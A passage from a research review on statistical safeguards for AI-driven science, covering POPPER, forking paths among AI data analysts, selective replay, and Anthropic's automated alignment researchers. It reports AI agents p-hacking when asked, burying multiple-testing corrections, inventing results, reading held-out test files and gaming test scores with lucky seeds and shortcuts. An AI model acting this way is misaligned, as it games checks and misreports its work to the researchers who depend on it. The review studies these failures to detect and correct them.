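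Many developers don't release the records that such an audit needs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that developers had published code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

### POPPER: several tests of one hypothesis

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that starts from a single hypothesis and has AI agents test its consequences one after another. One agent proposes a measurable consequence, a second program checks that the test is relevant, and another agent analyses the data and returns a p-value. POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10, which corresponds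 to a false positive rate of at most 10%. If the product hasn't reached 10 after a fixed number of tests, POPPER stops without accepting the hypothesis.

The conversion is e = κ p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. The paper's example, on whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the immune signal interleukin-2 (IL-2), is consistent with κ = 1/2, which gives e = 1/(2√p). Two of the p-values below are inferred from the running total.

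| Test | p-value | E-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to others in the IL-2 pathway? | about 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does ZAP70 activity rise and fall with that of IL-2 genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that change ZAP70 activity also affect the IL-2 pathway? | about 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare ZAP70 variants go with immune traits related to IL-2? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

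The two failed tests stayed in the record, and each halved the evidence. The conversion from p-values to evidence is strict, since a single test would need p ≤ 0.0025 to reach 10. Despite its name, POPPER cannot refute a hypothesis. It looks for evidence against the claim that there is no effect, so it can only support a hypothesis or leave it unproven.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, a collection of published findings from six fields, and on two sets of hypotheses about which genes regulate an immune signal. To measure false positives, they shuffled the columns of their datasets, which destroys any real relationship between the columns.

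| Method | Measure | DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | False positive rate | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER | Power | 64% | 58% | 59% |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values | False positive rate | 31% | 26% | 17% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | False positive rate | 13% | 34% | 30% |

POPPER's false positive rate stayed close to its 10% limit in all three tests. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, assumes independent tests and does not allow for optional stopping. POPPER's result depends on a capable model. The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false positive rate on the IL-2 hypotheses was 78%.

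Nine computational biologists tested some of the IL-2 hypotheses, with error rates and power similar to POPPER's, but the study was too small to establish that POPPER and the biologists were equally accurate. POPPER was nearly ten times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

The e-values are valid only if every "no effect" claim that POPPER tests is true whenever the main hypothesis is false. That is hard to guarantee in biology. ZAP70 and IL-2 genes are both active in immune cells, so their activity could rise and fall together across tissues even if ZAP70 did not regulate IL-2. Shuffling the data removes such correlations along with those that regulation causes. The measured error rates therefore show that POPPER rarely reports a false finding because of chance, but they don't measure how often it does so because two genes are correlated for another reason.

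The agent must also choose each test before seeing the data that the test will use. POPPER enforces this by showing the design agent only column names and descriptions. This safeguard would fail if POPPER tested a hypothesis on the same dataset where AutoDiscovery found it.

POPPER also doesn't limit the false discovery rate. If ten of every 100 hypotheses are true and POPPER has 60% power, it will accept six true ones and up to nine false ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave the correction to later work.

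### Rules that an agent cannot skip

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) proposes building the correction for multiple tests into the software. An agent can test a hypothesis only by calling a function that also updates an error budget for the whole stream of tests. The function sets the significance threshold, so the agent cannot call a p-value of 0.048 significant just because it is below 0.05.

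Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were true. Testing each at the usual 5% level found about 128 of the real effects but also produced 90 false positives, a false discovery rate of 41%. With the budget, the rate was 1.1%, but the system found only about 58 of the real effects.

Strict significance thresholds do not make a faulty test reliable. In a case study, an AI system tried five ways to improve a program that classifies wines. A common but faulty test, which treated overlapping parts of the same data as independent, gave three of the changes p-values below 0.0001, small enough to pass the strict thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave the same three changes p-values between 0.125 and 1. When Sargsyan applied both kinds of test to changes with no effect, the faulty test gave false positives 37% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the valid one.

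The held-out data also need to be kept where the AI's programs cannot reach them. Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to maximise its validation score and to load any validation data it could find. Every working program it wrote read the held-out file. When the same programs ran in an environment without the file, none succeeded in reading it. Programs written under ordinary instructions never tried to read the file, even though the prompt gave its location. Sargsyan has tested this barrier only as a separate component, not yet connected to the rest of the system.

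In this design, each hypothesis gets its own portion of held-out data, so earlier results can't affect later tests. In a long search, these portions become very small. Dividing 5,000 held-out examples among 500 hypotheses leaves ten for each, far too few to detect most effects. The software also cannot detect whether the agent has chosen a weak method for comparison, which would make almost any new method look good.

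*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* goes further, arguing that an AI-assisted claim should come with the best attempt to refute it, and that reviewers should use their own agents to try to disprove it. Researchers used to be able to excuse skipping such checks because they took time, but an agent that produces analyses with almost no effort can produce refutation attempts just as easily.

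The paper cites POPPER as evidence that this is feasible, but objects that POPPER has so far only reanalysed existing databases. Further analysis of the same observations cannot remove a bias in how they were collected, whereas an experiment that switched off ZAP70 and measured IL-2 could show whether ZAP70 regulates IL-2 or is merely correlated with it. An agent might also meet the proposed standard by choosing weak tests that its claim was sure to survive, which is a good reason to have someone else choose the tests.

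### Random experiments and the illusion of success

Adversarial experiments still rely on a theory to decide what to test. Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman question that reliance in *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*. They simulated groups of scientists exploring an artificial world whose objects had 20 or 100 measurable properties and fell into two, ten or 30 clusters. In each experiment, a simulated scientist fixed the value of one property and recorded others. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network trained to summarise that scientist's data.

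Simulated scientists using the confirmation strategy experimented near observations that their theory explained well, while those using the falsification strategy experimented near observations it explained badly. Others looked where two scientists' theories disagreed, sought data unlike anything they had seen, or chose at random. Dubova and colleagues ran about 9,000 simulations and measured each theory's error twice, on the data its group had collected and on a representative sample of the whole world. The table shows each strategy's average difference in error from random choice, in arbitrary units. Negative numbers mean less error.

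| Strategy | Error on the group's own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |

All three theory-driven strategies produced worse theories than random experiments did. The theories seemed better to the scientists because these strategies led them to collect less varied data, which were easier to explain. The confirmation strategy produced the worst theories, even though they appeared to be the best.

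Overfitting alone does not explain this, because groups whose theories fitted their own data better also tended, overall, to understand the world better. But fit was misleading for comparing strategies, because each strategy determined the data on which its theories were judged. Starting with a theory trained on up to 100 random observations per scientist did not change the ranking of the strategies.

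How far this carries over to real science depends on what the scientists want to know. The goal in the simulation is to describe the whole simulated world accurately, and random experiments suit that goal because they supply varied and representative data. Many searches have a narrower goal. In Ioannidis's example of the search for schizophrenia genes, almost every variant chosen at random would be irrelevant, so a theory that shortens the list helps even if it excludes some relevant variants. The robot chemist in Liverpool was likewise searching for one good mixture, which did not require an accurate model of all the bad ones.

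The simulated theories were also very simple. A network with three or six hidden units cannot describe 30 clusters in detail, so fitting data from one part of the simulated world can make it less accurate elsewhere. A more flexible theory might lose less accuracy by concentrating on one area. Dubova and colleagues note that they scored every scientist on the whole world, which gives no credit for specialising, and that theory-driven experiments may be easier or quicker to carry out. They also accept that some targeted machine learning methods work better than random sampling when the methods' assumptions hold.

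The strategy they call falsification is weaker than what Popper had in mind. It collects more data near a past failure but does not design a test to decide between two explanations. Its poor result is therefore not evidence against POPPER or against well-designed adversarial experiments.

AutoDiscovery resembles the simulated strategies in that it returns to areas where results contradicted its expectations. But its dataset is fixed, so its choices can make the list of findings unrepresentative but cannot make the data less varied. The simulation applies more directly to a robot laboratory that runs new experiments near its earlier successes and then evaluates its model by how well it predicts their results.

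Such a laboratory could choose some experiments at random and use them only to test its model. Mixing a few random experiments into the search is not enough. The simulated scientists who followed a theory chose 10% of their experiments at random, but they judged their theories on all their data together, and the illusion remained.

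## AI data analysts with many defensible analyses

Many researchers now give an AI agent a dataset and a question and let it choose the analysis. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, cite a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, including 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents. The agent decides which people to include, how to measure the outcome and which statistical model to fit, but it cannot collect new data.

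These are the forking paths that Gelman and Loken described, and human researchers who take different paths reach different answers. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) describe a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Such studies take months to organise, but AI agents can repeat them in hours.

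### How far AI analysts disagree

Bertran and colleagues ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three questions: the red-card question, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. The researchers told every analyst exactly which quantity to estimate, so that the analysts would not disagree because they were answering different questions. A separate AI auditor read each transcript and rejected a third of the runs. In pilot runs, some agents had invented their results or recalled the published answer instead of analysing the data.

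The 3,303 remaining runs still produced conflicting results. On the television question, estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as how many control variables to include and whether to pool surveys from different years.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of language model. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trends in the trading of a large US stock fund. The agents often measured the same thing in different ways, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently tended to use different methods from Claude Opus 4.6. Rerunning a single model many times can therefore understate the range of defensible answers.

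Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, mapped this range for one much-studied question, whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Sixty agents analysed the same survey of about 152,000 people and fitted about 100 models each. After an AI reviewer removed faulty analyses, 4,392 remained, of which 71% gave a negative effect and the rest a positive one. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country strongly tended to give negative effects, while those that used the number of recent arrivals tended to give positive ones.

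It is less certain that all these analyses were sound. In a related experiment by Miao and colleagues, the AI reviewer passed 86% of 160 final reports. Human experts checked 40 of them, and 78% passed by majority vote. The AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 70% of the 40, but if it passed 86% of these reports too, about 70% agreement would be expected by chance. The experts also agreed only modestly with one another. The reviews therefore show that most reports looked acceptable to a reader, but they are weak evidence about whether any particular report was sound.

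### When the agent has a belief or a request to satisfy

In that experiment, Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs on four questions and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 to report. For the immigration question, the agents estimated the change in welfare support for each percentage point of immigrants in the population. The two sides' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.8 among human teams with opposing views. A gap of 0.8 points remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real link between immigration and welfare support.

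The pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as they explored. In one case, two agents saw essentially the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. The gap widened again when the agents chose which model to report.

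In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied the same question and got a different result. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times per prompt. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy did not shift their average estimates. The researchers then explicitly asked the agents to select the results closest to that hypothesis.

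| Agent and prompt | Significant negative estimates | Runs that declared the hypothesis supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, asked for supportive results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, asked for supportive results | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's conclusions changed far more than its estimates. Under the request, 12 of its 20 plans had no rule for what would count as support, and at least ten of those runs declared the hypothesis supported. Under the neutral prompt, nine plans had no such rule, but only two of those runs declared support. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias is in interpretation, not estimation.

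The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. Twenty runs per prompt are too few to rule out a moderate shift in the estimates. Codex's share of significant *positive* estimates also fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, which is the direction the request favoured. The percentages cover every model an agent fitted, an average of 53 per run for Claude Code under the neutral prompt, so they would hardly change if an agent fitted 53 ordinary models and based its conclusion on the most favourable one. Miao and colleagues, by contrast, looked at the one model each agent chose to report.

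This difference in measurement explains part of the conflict between the two studies, and changes in the language models explain more of it. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment using the same prompts and a corrected version of the data. They reproduced the effect with the original model, but it disappeared with newer ones.

| Model | Anti-immigration agents with a significant negative result | Pro-immigration agents with a significant positive result |
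|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, original study | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeated | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | none | none |
| GPT-6-Luna | none | none |

The newer models seem to resist a stated belief, but a request for a particular kind of result has a stronger effect. Bertran and colleagues had already seen this difference in older models. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed their analysts' conclusions only modestly. The share of analysts that declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between those told it was implausible and those explicitly encouraged to search for support. The auditor rejected 57% of the encouraged runs, but the shift also appeared among the runs it passed.

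The wording of the request matters too. Asher and colleagues tested this in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026). P-hacking means trying analyses until one is statistically significant. According to a summary on PyPI, a site for Python software, they ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an open request for significant results and called it misconduct, but both complied when the request was worded differently. A refusal in one test therefore doesn't reliably predict how an agent will respond to another prompt.

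### "Compelling" findings in data without effects

A request that sounds proper can still lead an AI agent to search through many analyses for a finding. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, recorded after 6 and 12 months. They asked the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and told it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

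| Agent | Trials in which it reported a result with p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

Testing every outcome once at each date takes 18 tests. If these were independent, at least one would be significant 1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60% of the time, so the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is about what this simple search would produce. GPT-6-Luna's rate of 98% would take the equivalent of about 76 independent tests, so it must also have exploited other choices, such as which participants to include.

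The agents partly disclosed these searches. Somewhere in their reports, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing, typically counting more than 300 tests. GPT-6-Luna did so for 58%. But no agent returned the corrected p-value as its main result, and the opening paragraphs gave it for only 7% to 25% of the significant findings, so someone who read only the opening would usually miss it.

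### The Agentic Bootstrap

One remedy is to compare a reported result with the results of many other defensible analyses. Miao and colleagues call their version the Agentic Bootstrap. A language model first writes roles for the analysts, which in the immigration study were pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral. Twenty agents in each role then analyse the data and record every model they fit, including those they would not have reported. An AI reviewer removes faulty analyses, and the rest form a reference distribution. In the immigration study, this distribution consisted of the 4,392 analyses described above, which cost about $100 to produce.

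The m-value measures how far out a reported result lies in this distribution. Using z, the estimate divided by its standard error, it is

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with z at or below the reported value, share at or above it).

One human team's analysis had z = −12.2, so its p-value was tiny. Its m-value was 0.03, so about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least as negative.

The 95% Agentic Bootstrap interval contains the middle 95% of the reference distribution. For the immigration question, it runs from z = −5.3, a strongly significant negative effect, to z = 2.9, a significant positive one. It shows the range of results from the agents' analyses of this one dataset. Unlike a 95% confidence interval, it is not designed to contain the true effect 95% of the time. If all the agents used the same misleading measure of immigration, their results could agree closely and still be wrong.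 Measured in effect size, the interval was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty here than the sampling of people did.

Miao and colleagues also applied the method to 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If these had been random draws from the reference distribution, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents' significant analyses. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

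Another possible explanation is that about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, and unusual methods can give unusual results without any selection. The teams also contributed about 21 analyses each, so most of these were not a team's single favourite.

The m-value also depends on which agents are in the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views would make very negative results look more ordinary, even with the same data and reported analysis. If newer models don't follow their assigned roles, the comparison may instead be too narrow, because the roles may no longer lead them to explore the full range of defensible analyses.

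Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose a lighter screen in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They make reasonable changes to the analysis and check whether the agent can still distinguish a real signal from noise.

### Selective replay

Gelman and Loken's difficulty with forking paths was that nobody knows which test a researcher would have run on different data. With an AI agent, one can find out by restarting it with the same instructions and no memory of its earlier work, giving it data it has not seen, and repeating this hundreds of times. A human analyst cannot forget the first set of results, and hiring hundreds of new teams would be far too expensive.

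A search that follows fixed rules shows the principle most clearly. The PyPI page describes a teaching tool that tried 1,000 defensible analyses of simulated data with no effect, the best of which had p = 0.001. The tool then ran the same search on 200 other datasets with no effect, and the probability of finding a result at least that significant was 64%. The p-value of the whole search was therefore 0.64.

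For real data, it is hard to create datasets with no effect that resemble the original in every respect an agent might notice. Gunsilius and colleagues use random parts of the original data instead. Their procedure, selective replay, works as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis, its p-value p and the code.
2. A program draws many random subsamples, often a tenth of the size of the full dataset, and runs the agent's code on each. A subsample is favourable if its p-value is p or lower.
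3. New copies of the agent receive the original prompt and one subsample each, and choose their own analyses.
4. Each copy writes down its statistical model and hypothesis, then judges whether they match the original ones.
5. The researcher calculates a₁, the share of copies that chose the original analysis on favourable subsamples, and a₀, the share that chose it on the others.

The corrected p-value is

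p a₁ / [p a₁ + (1 − p) a₀].

If there is no effect, a share p of all datasets is favourable. The numerator is the chance that a dataset is favourable and the agent reports this analysis. The denominator is the chance that the agent reports this analysis, whether or not the dataset is favourable. The corrected value is therefore the probability of a p-value this low among the datasets on which the agent would report this analysis. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often for favourable and unfavourable datasets, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same.

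The subsamples contain no repeated rows, because an agent might notice duplicates and change its behaviour. In early trials, agents noticed when the documented sample size did not match the data and spent time trying to reconcile the two. Small subsamples also retain less of any chance pattern that may have led the agent to choose its original analysis.

Gunsilius and colleagues tried this on the data from a 1994 study by the economists Card and Krueger, who compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. It reported that the increase had added about three employees per restaurant, with p = 0.025. Its copies chose the same analysis on 143 of 1,135 favourable subsamples (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 others (7.2%), so the corrected p-value is

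0.0252 × 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) ≈ 0.043.

The upper bound, which allows for the limited number of replays, is 0.052, so the finding just misses significance under the method's cautious rule. The copies selected for low p-values when they chose a measure of employment and when they decided whether to control for the restaurant chain. They were between 2 and 12.6 times as likely to choose an option when it gave the lowest p-value.

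Other agents behaved differently on these data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of selection, and in its run on the full data it declined to lead with the smallest of about 30 p-values. GPT-6.1-Sol did select, but as a correction it multiplied its p-value of 0.027 by 26, the number of analyses it had run. This gave 0.70, while replay gave 0.053. The agent's correction has no firm basis because the number of analyses depends on the data. GPT-6.1-Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194 across the subsamples.

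A result can also be typical of defensible analyses and still be selected. In another test, a fictional pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding. The model tested six measures of welfare support and reported the one with "the clearest negative estimate", which was presumably not what the think tank wanted. In its log, it described testing the other measures as a check, not a search for results. But its copies chose this analysis about two and a half times as often on favourable subsamples as on others. Replay, which measures how much the choice of analysis depended on the data, raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. The Agentic Bootstrap, which measures how unusual an answer is, gave an unremarkable m-value of 0.23.

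### What replay achieves and what it assumes

In the simulated employment trials, GPT-6-Luna's copies chose the original analysis on 10.1% of favourable subsamples and 0.31% of the others. At those average rates, a reported p-value of 0.01 would rise to about 0.25. Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from three published studies, in which they scrambled the treatment or invented one. In other simulated trials, the programme did increase employment.

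| Data | Significant by the agent's own p-value | Significant after replay |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Published studies with a placebo treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% |

Replay brought the false positive rate close to the intended 5%, but it required 640 extra agent runs per dataset in the first row and 240 in the others. In 19 of the 99 trials in the first row, none of the copies chose the original analysis. When this happens, the method gives no estimate and treats the finding as not significant, which helps keep the false positive rate down.

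Fresh data would work better than replay. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' chosen analyses on new trials of the same size, 68% were significant at the smaller effect and 98% at the larger one. If new data are unavailable, a researcher can hold out half the existing data for the test. At the smaller effect, a test of employment fixed in advance had 79% power on all 2,000 participants. On half of them, it would have about 50% power at the smaller effect and about 86% at the larger one. A split would therefore do about as well as replay if the agent always picked the right outcome, and worse if it sometimes picked a wrong one. However, a split needs no extra agent runs. Replay's main advantage is that a researcher can apply it after an agent has used the whole dataset.

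The correction depends on several assumptions. The researcher must write the prompt without looking at the data and must not steer the agent during the analysis, because the replays can't reproduce the researcher's choices. The people or groups in the dataset must be independent of one another, which rules out time series. The agent must describe its analysis accurately and choose the same analysis often enough for the replays to measure how it chooses. A vague prompt such as "find me something interesting" makes the agent less likely to repeat an analysis that often.

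Replay cannot correct for the wrong test, so the p-value must also be valid for an analysis fixed in advance. Agents do not always meet this condition. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme values in cancer data but still used a linear regression, which those values distorted.

The hardest assumption to check is that the agent chooses analyses the same way on small subsamples as on the full data. An effect that is visible among 2,000 people can be undetectable among 200. If such an effect influenced the agent's original choice, the replays may not reveal that influence, and running more of them won't help.

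### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Researchers also use language models to label data, for example to judge which of two food diaries contains fewer calories. They can p-hack by rewording the prompt or changing the settings until the labels support their hypothesis. Ordinary preregistration does little to prevent this, because a researcher can try many prompts on an existing model before registering one.

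Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the study for a model that nobody has released yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then publishes the exact prompts, settings, data and statistical tests, along with a rule precise enough for an outsider to determine which future models are eligible. Only the result from the first eligible model released afterwards counts.

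The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, the models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which were presumably all written by humans. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days in a diary had fewer calories, although neither day was lower on average. A combination counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or at least 53% of the second days as lower in calories. The next model failed to reproduce the hack in 73.9% of cases on the reviews and 72.7% on the diaries.

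Thomas and colleagues then followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment in March 2026, and the first eligible model was Grok 4.20. Six of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model failed on the new one.

The diary figure is weaker evidence than it seems. That task had only 100 pairs of days, so a model guessing at random would reach 53% accuracy about 31% of the time. A hack that was pure luck would therefore disappear with the next such model 69% of the time, only slightly below the observed 72.7%. The reviews provide better evidence because the true share of AI-written text there was zero. About a quarter of the hacks still survived there, so the protocol reduces p-hacking but doesn't hold false positives to 5%.

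The same commitment could stop a researcher from tuning an AI data analyst's prompt to the quirks of one model. But it would not remove a chance pattern from a fixed dataset, because the next model would analyse the same rows.

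## Automated alignment researchers at Anthropic

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and to detect when they do not. Much of their work consists of training a model in a new way and then testing whether it has become, for example, more honest or harder to trick.

In two studies in 2026, researchers at Anthropic gave this work to AI agents. The agents proposed training methods, ran them, and used the scores to decide what to try next, much as in the autoresearch loop. But a test of honesty covers only a few of the situations in which a model might lie, so the winning method may have scored best by luck, or it may raise the score without fixing the failure.

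### Nine agents and one score

The first study, from April, concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers use this problem as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues assigned the problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The weak teacher was a language model with half a billion parameters, and the strong student had four billion. In the main task, the student had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better.

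The score was the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

All three terms measure performance on the test data, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance when it is trained on correct labels. With a teacher at 60% accuracy, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 combined hours of work, and cost about $18,000.

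### When the test set guides the search

The agents had no access to the correct labels. They could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked, and it returned the performance gap recovered on held-out test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring essentially turned their test set into a validation set.

Agents exploited this by picking lucky random seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the best-scoring model, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.

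Part of the improvement such a search finds is real, because one seed can produce a better model than another, and that model stays better on new questions. But this advantage belongs to that one model, not the method, so anyone who reruns the method should expect an average result. The rest of the improvement is luck on the particular test questions, and it disappears on new ones. A fair score for a method is its average over fresh seeds and fresh questions.

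The measure also magnifies noise, because it divides by the gap. In the example above, the gap is 20 points, so each point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the measure. With 2,000 test questions, the standard error of the student's accuracy is about one point, and the best of 150 equally good models with independent errors would look about 0.13 better than it is. That is much less than the difference between 0.23 and 0.97. The inflation could be larger, though, if an agent builds each generation on the last winner, because it can then accumulate information about the test answers, as the vote of the 500 random rules did.

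Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed such exploits only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and still used the same tricks.

### Testing the methods elsewhere

Results on data that played no part in the search are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to two new tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions and computer programs were correct. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

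The researchers allowed changes to the methods' settings on the new tasks, but not to the methods themselves. If they chose those settings by test score, the transfer figures also partly reflect luck, though this tuning involved far fewer choices than the original search.

They had kept mathematics and code out of the search because agents there found many ways to score well without learning from the weak teacher. These shortcuts also worked on separate test sets with different or harder problems, so changing the problems did not expose them. The two transferred methods came from the chat task, where the agents could not learn such shortcuts.

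A trial on a production model was less successful. The researchers adapted one method to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, and the best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, the researchers used a different one, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat task. The trial therefore didn't test the method that scored 0.97. The method they used estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using the strong model's own preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too faint to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences too crudely, so the trial doesn't show that the method fails on large models.

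### Ten alignment failures

The second study, from August, had a more careful design. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten known alignment failures in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing a leaderboard and a forum. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

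Before training, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the result. A second AI model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's answers. A separate program then scored the trained model. Writing the paper first is a form of preregistration for each method, but it does not limit how many methods an agent may try.

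For each failure, the agents tuned their methods against three to five public benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, so an improvement from 50% to 75% closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven and zero if any benchmark doesn't improve. For example, a method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 32%, although the ordinary average is 55%.

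The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best score for each failure.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
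| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
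| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents were trying to raise these scores. Chen and colleagues state that each winner's score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. Each benchmark had about 200 test examples, so at 60% accuracy the standard error is 3.5 points, or 7% of the gap if the untrained model scored 50%. With four such benchmarks, the standard error of the overall score is about 3.5%, and the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 9 percentage points too high. The real bias is probably smaller, because the methods differed in quality and were all tested on the same questions.

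With an error of that size, luck could account for a good part of the agents' lead over human researchers on sycophancy, but it cannot explain their lead on jailbreaks. The study collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. On sycophancy, the best usable human idea closed 12% of the gap, compared with the agents' 26%. On jailbreaks, the figures were 10% and 67%.

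The comparison is also uneven because the human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. On average, the agents needed 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

Starting from human ideas also made no difference. In 30 new runs that each began from a researcher's idea, the agents did about as well as in 30 runs without one. In a test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas did not improve results either, and the agents converged on similar methods after about 20 attempts. But in April, giving the agents different starting directions had clearly raised their final score, though that comparison used only one team of nine agents per condition.

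### The held-out benchmark and the Petri audit

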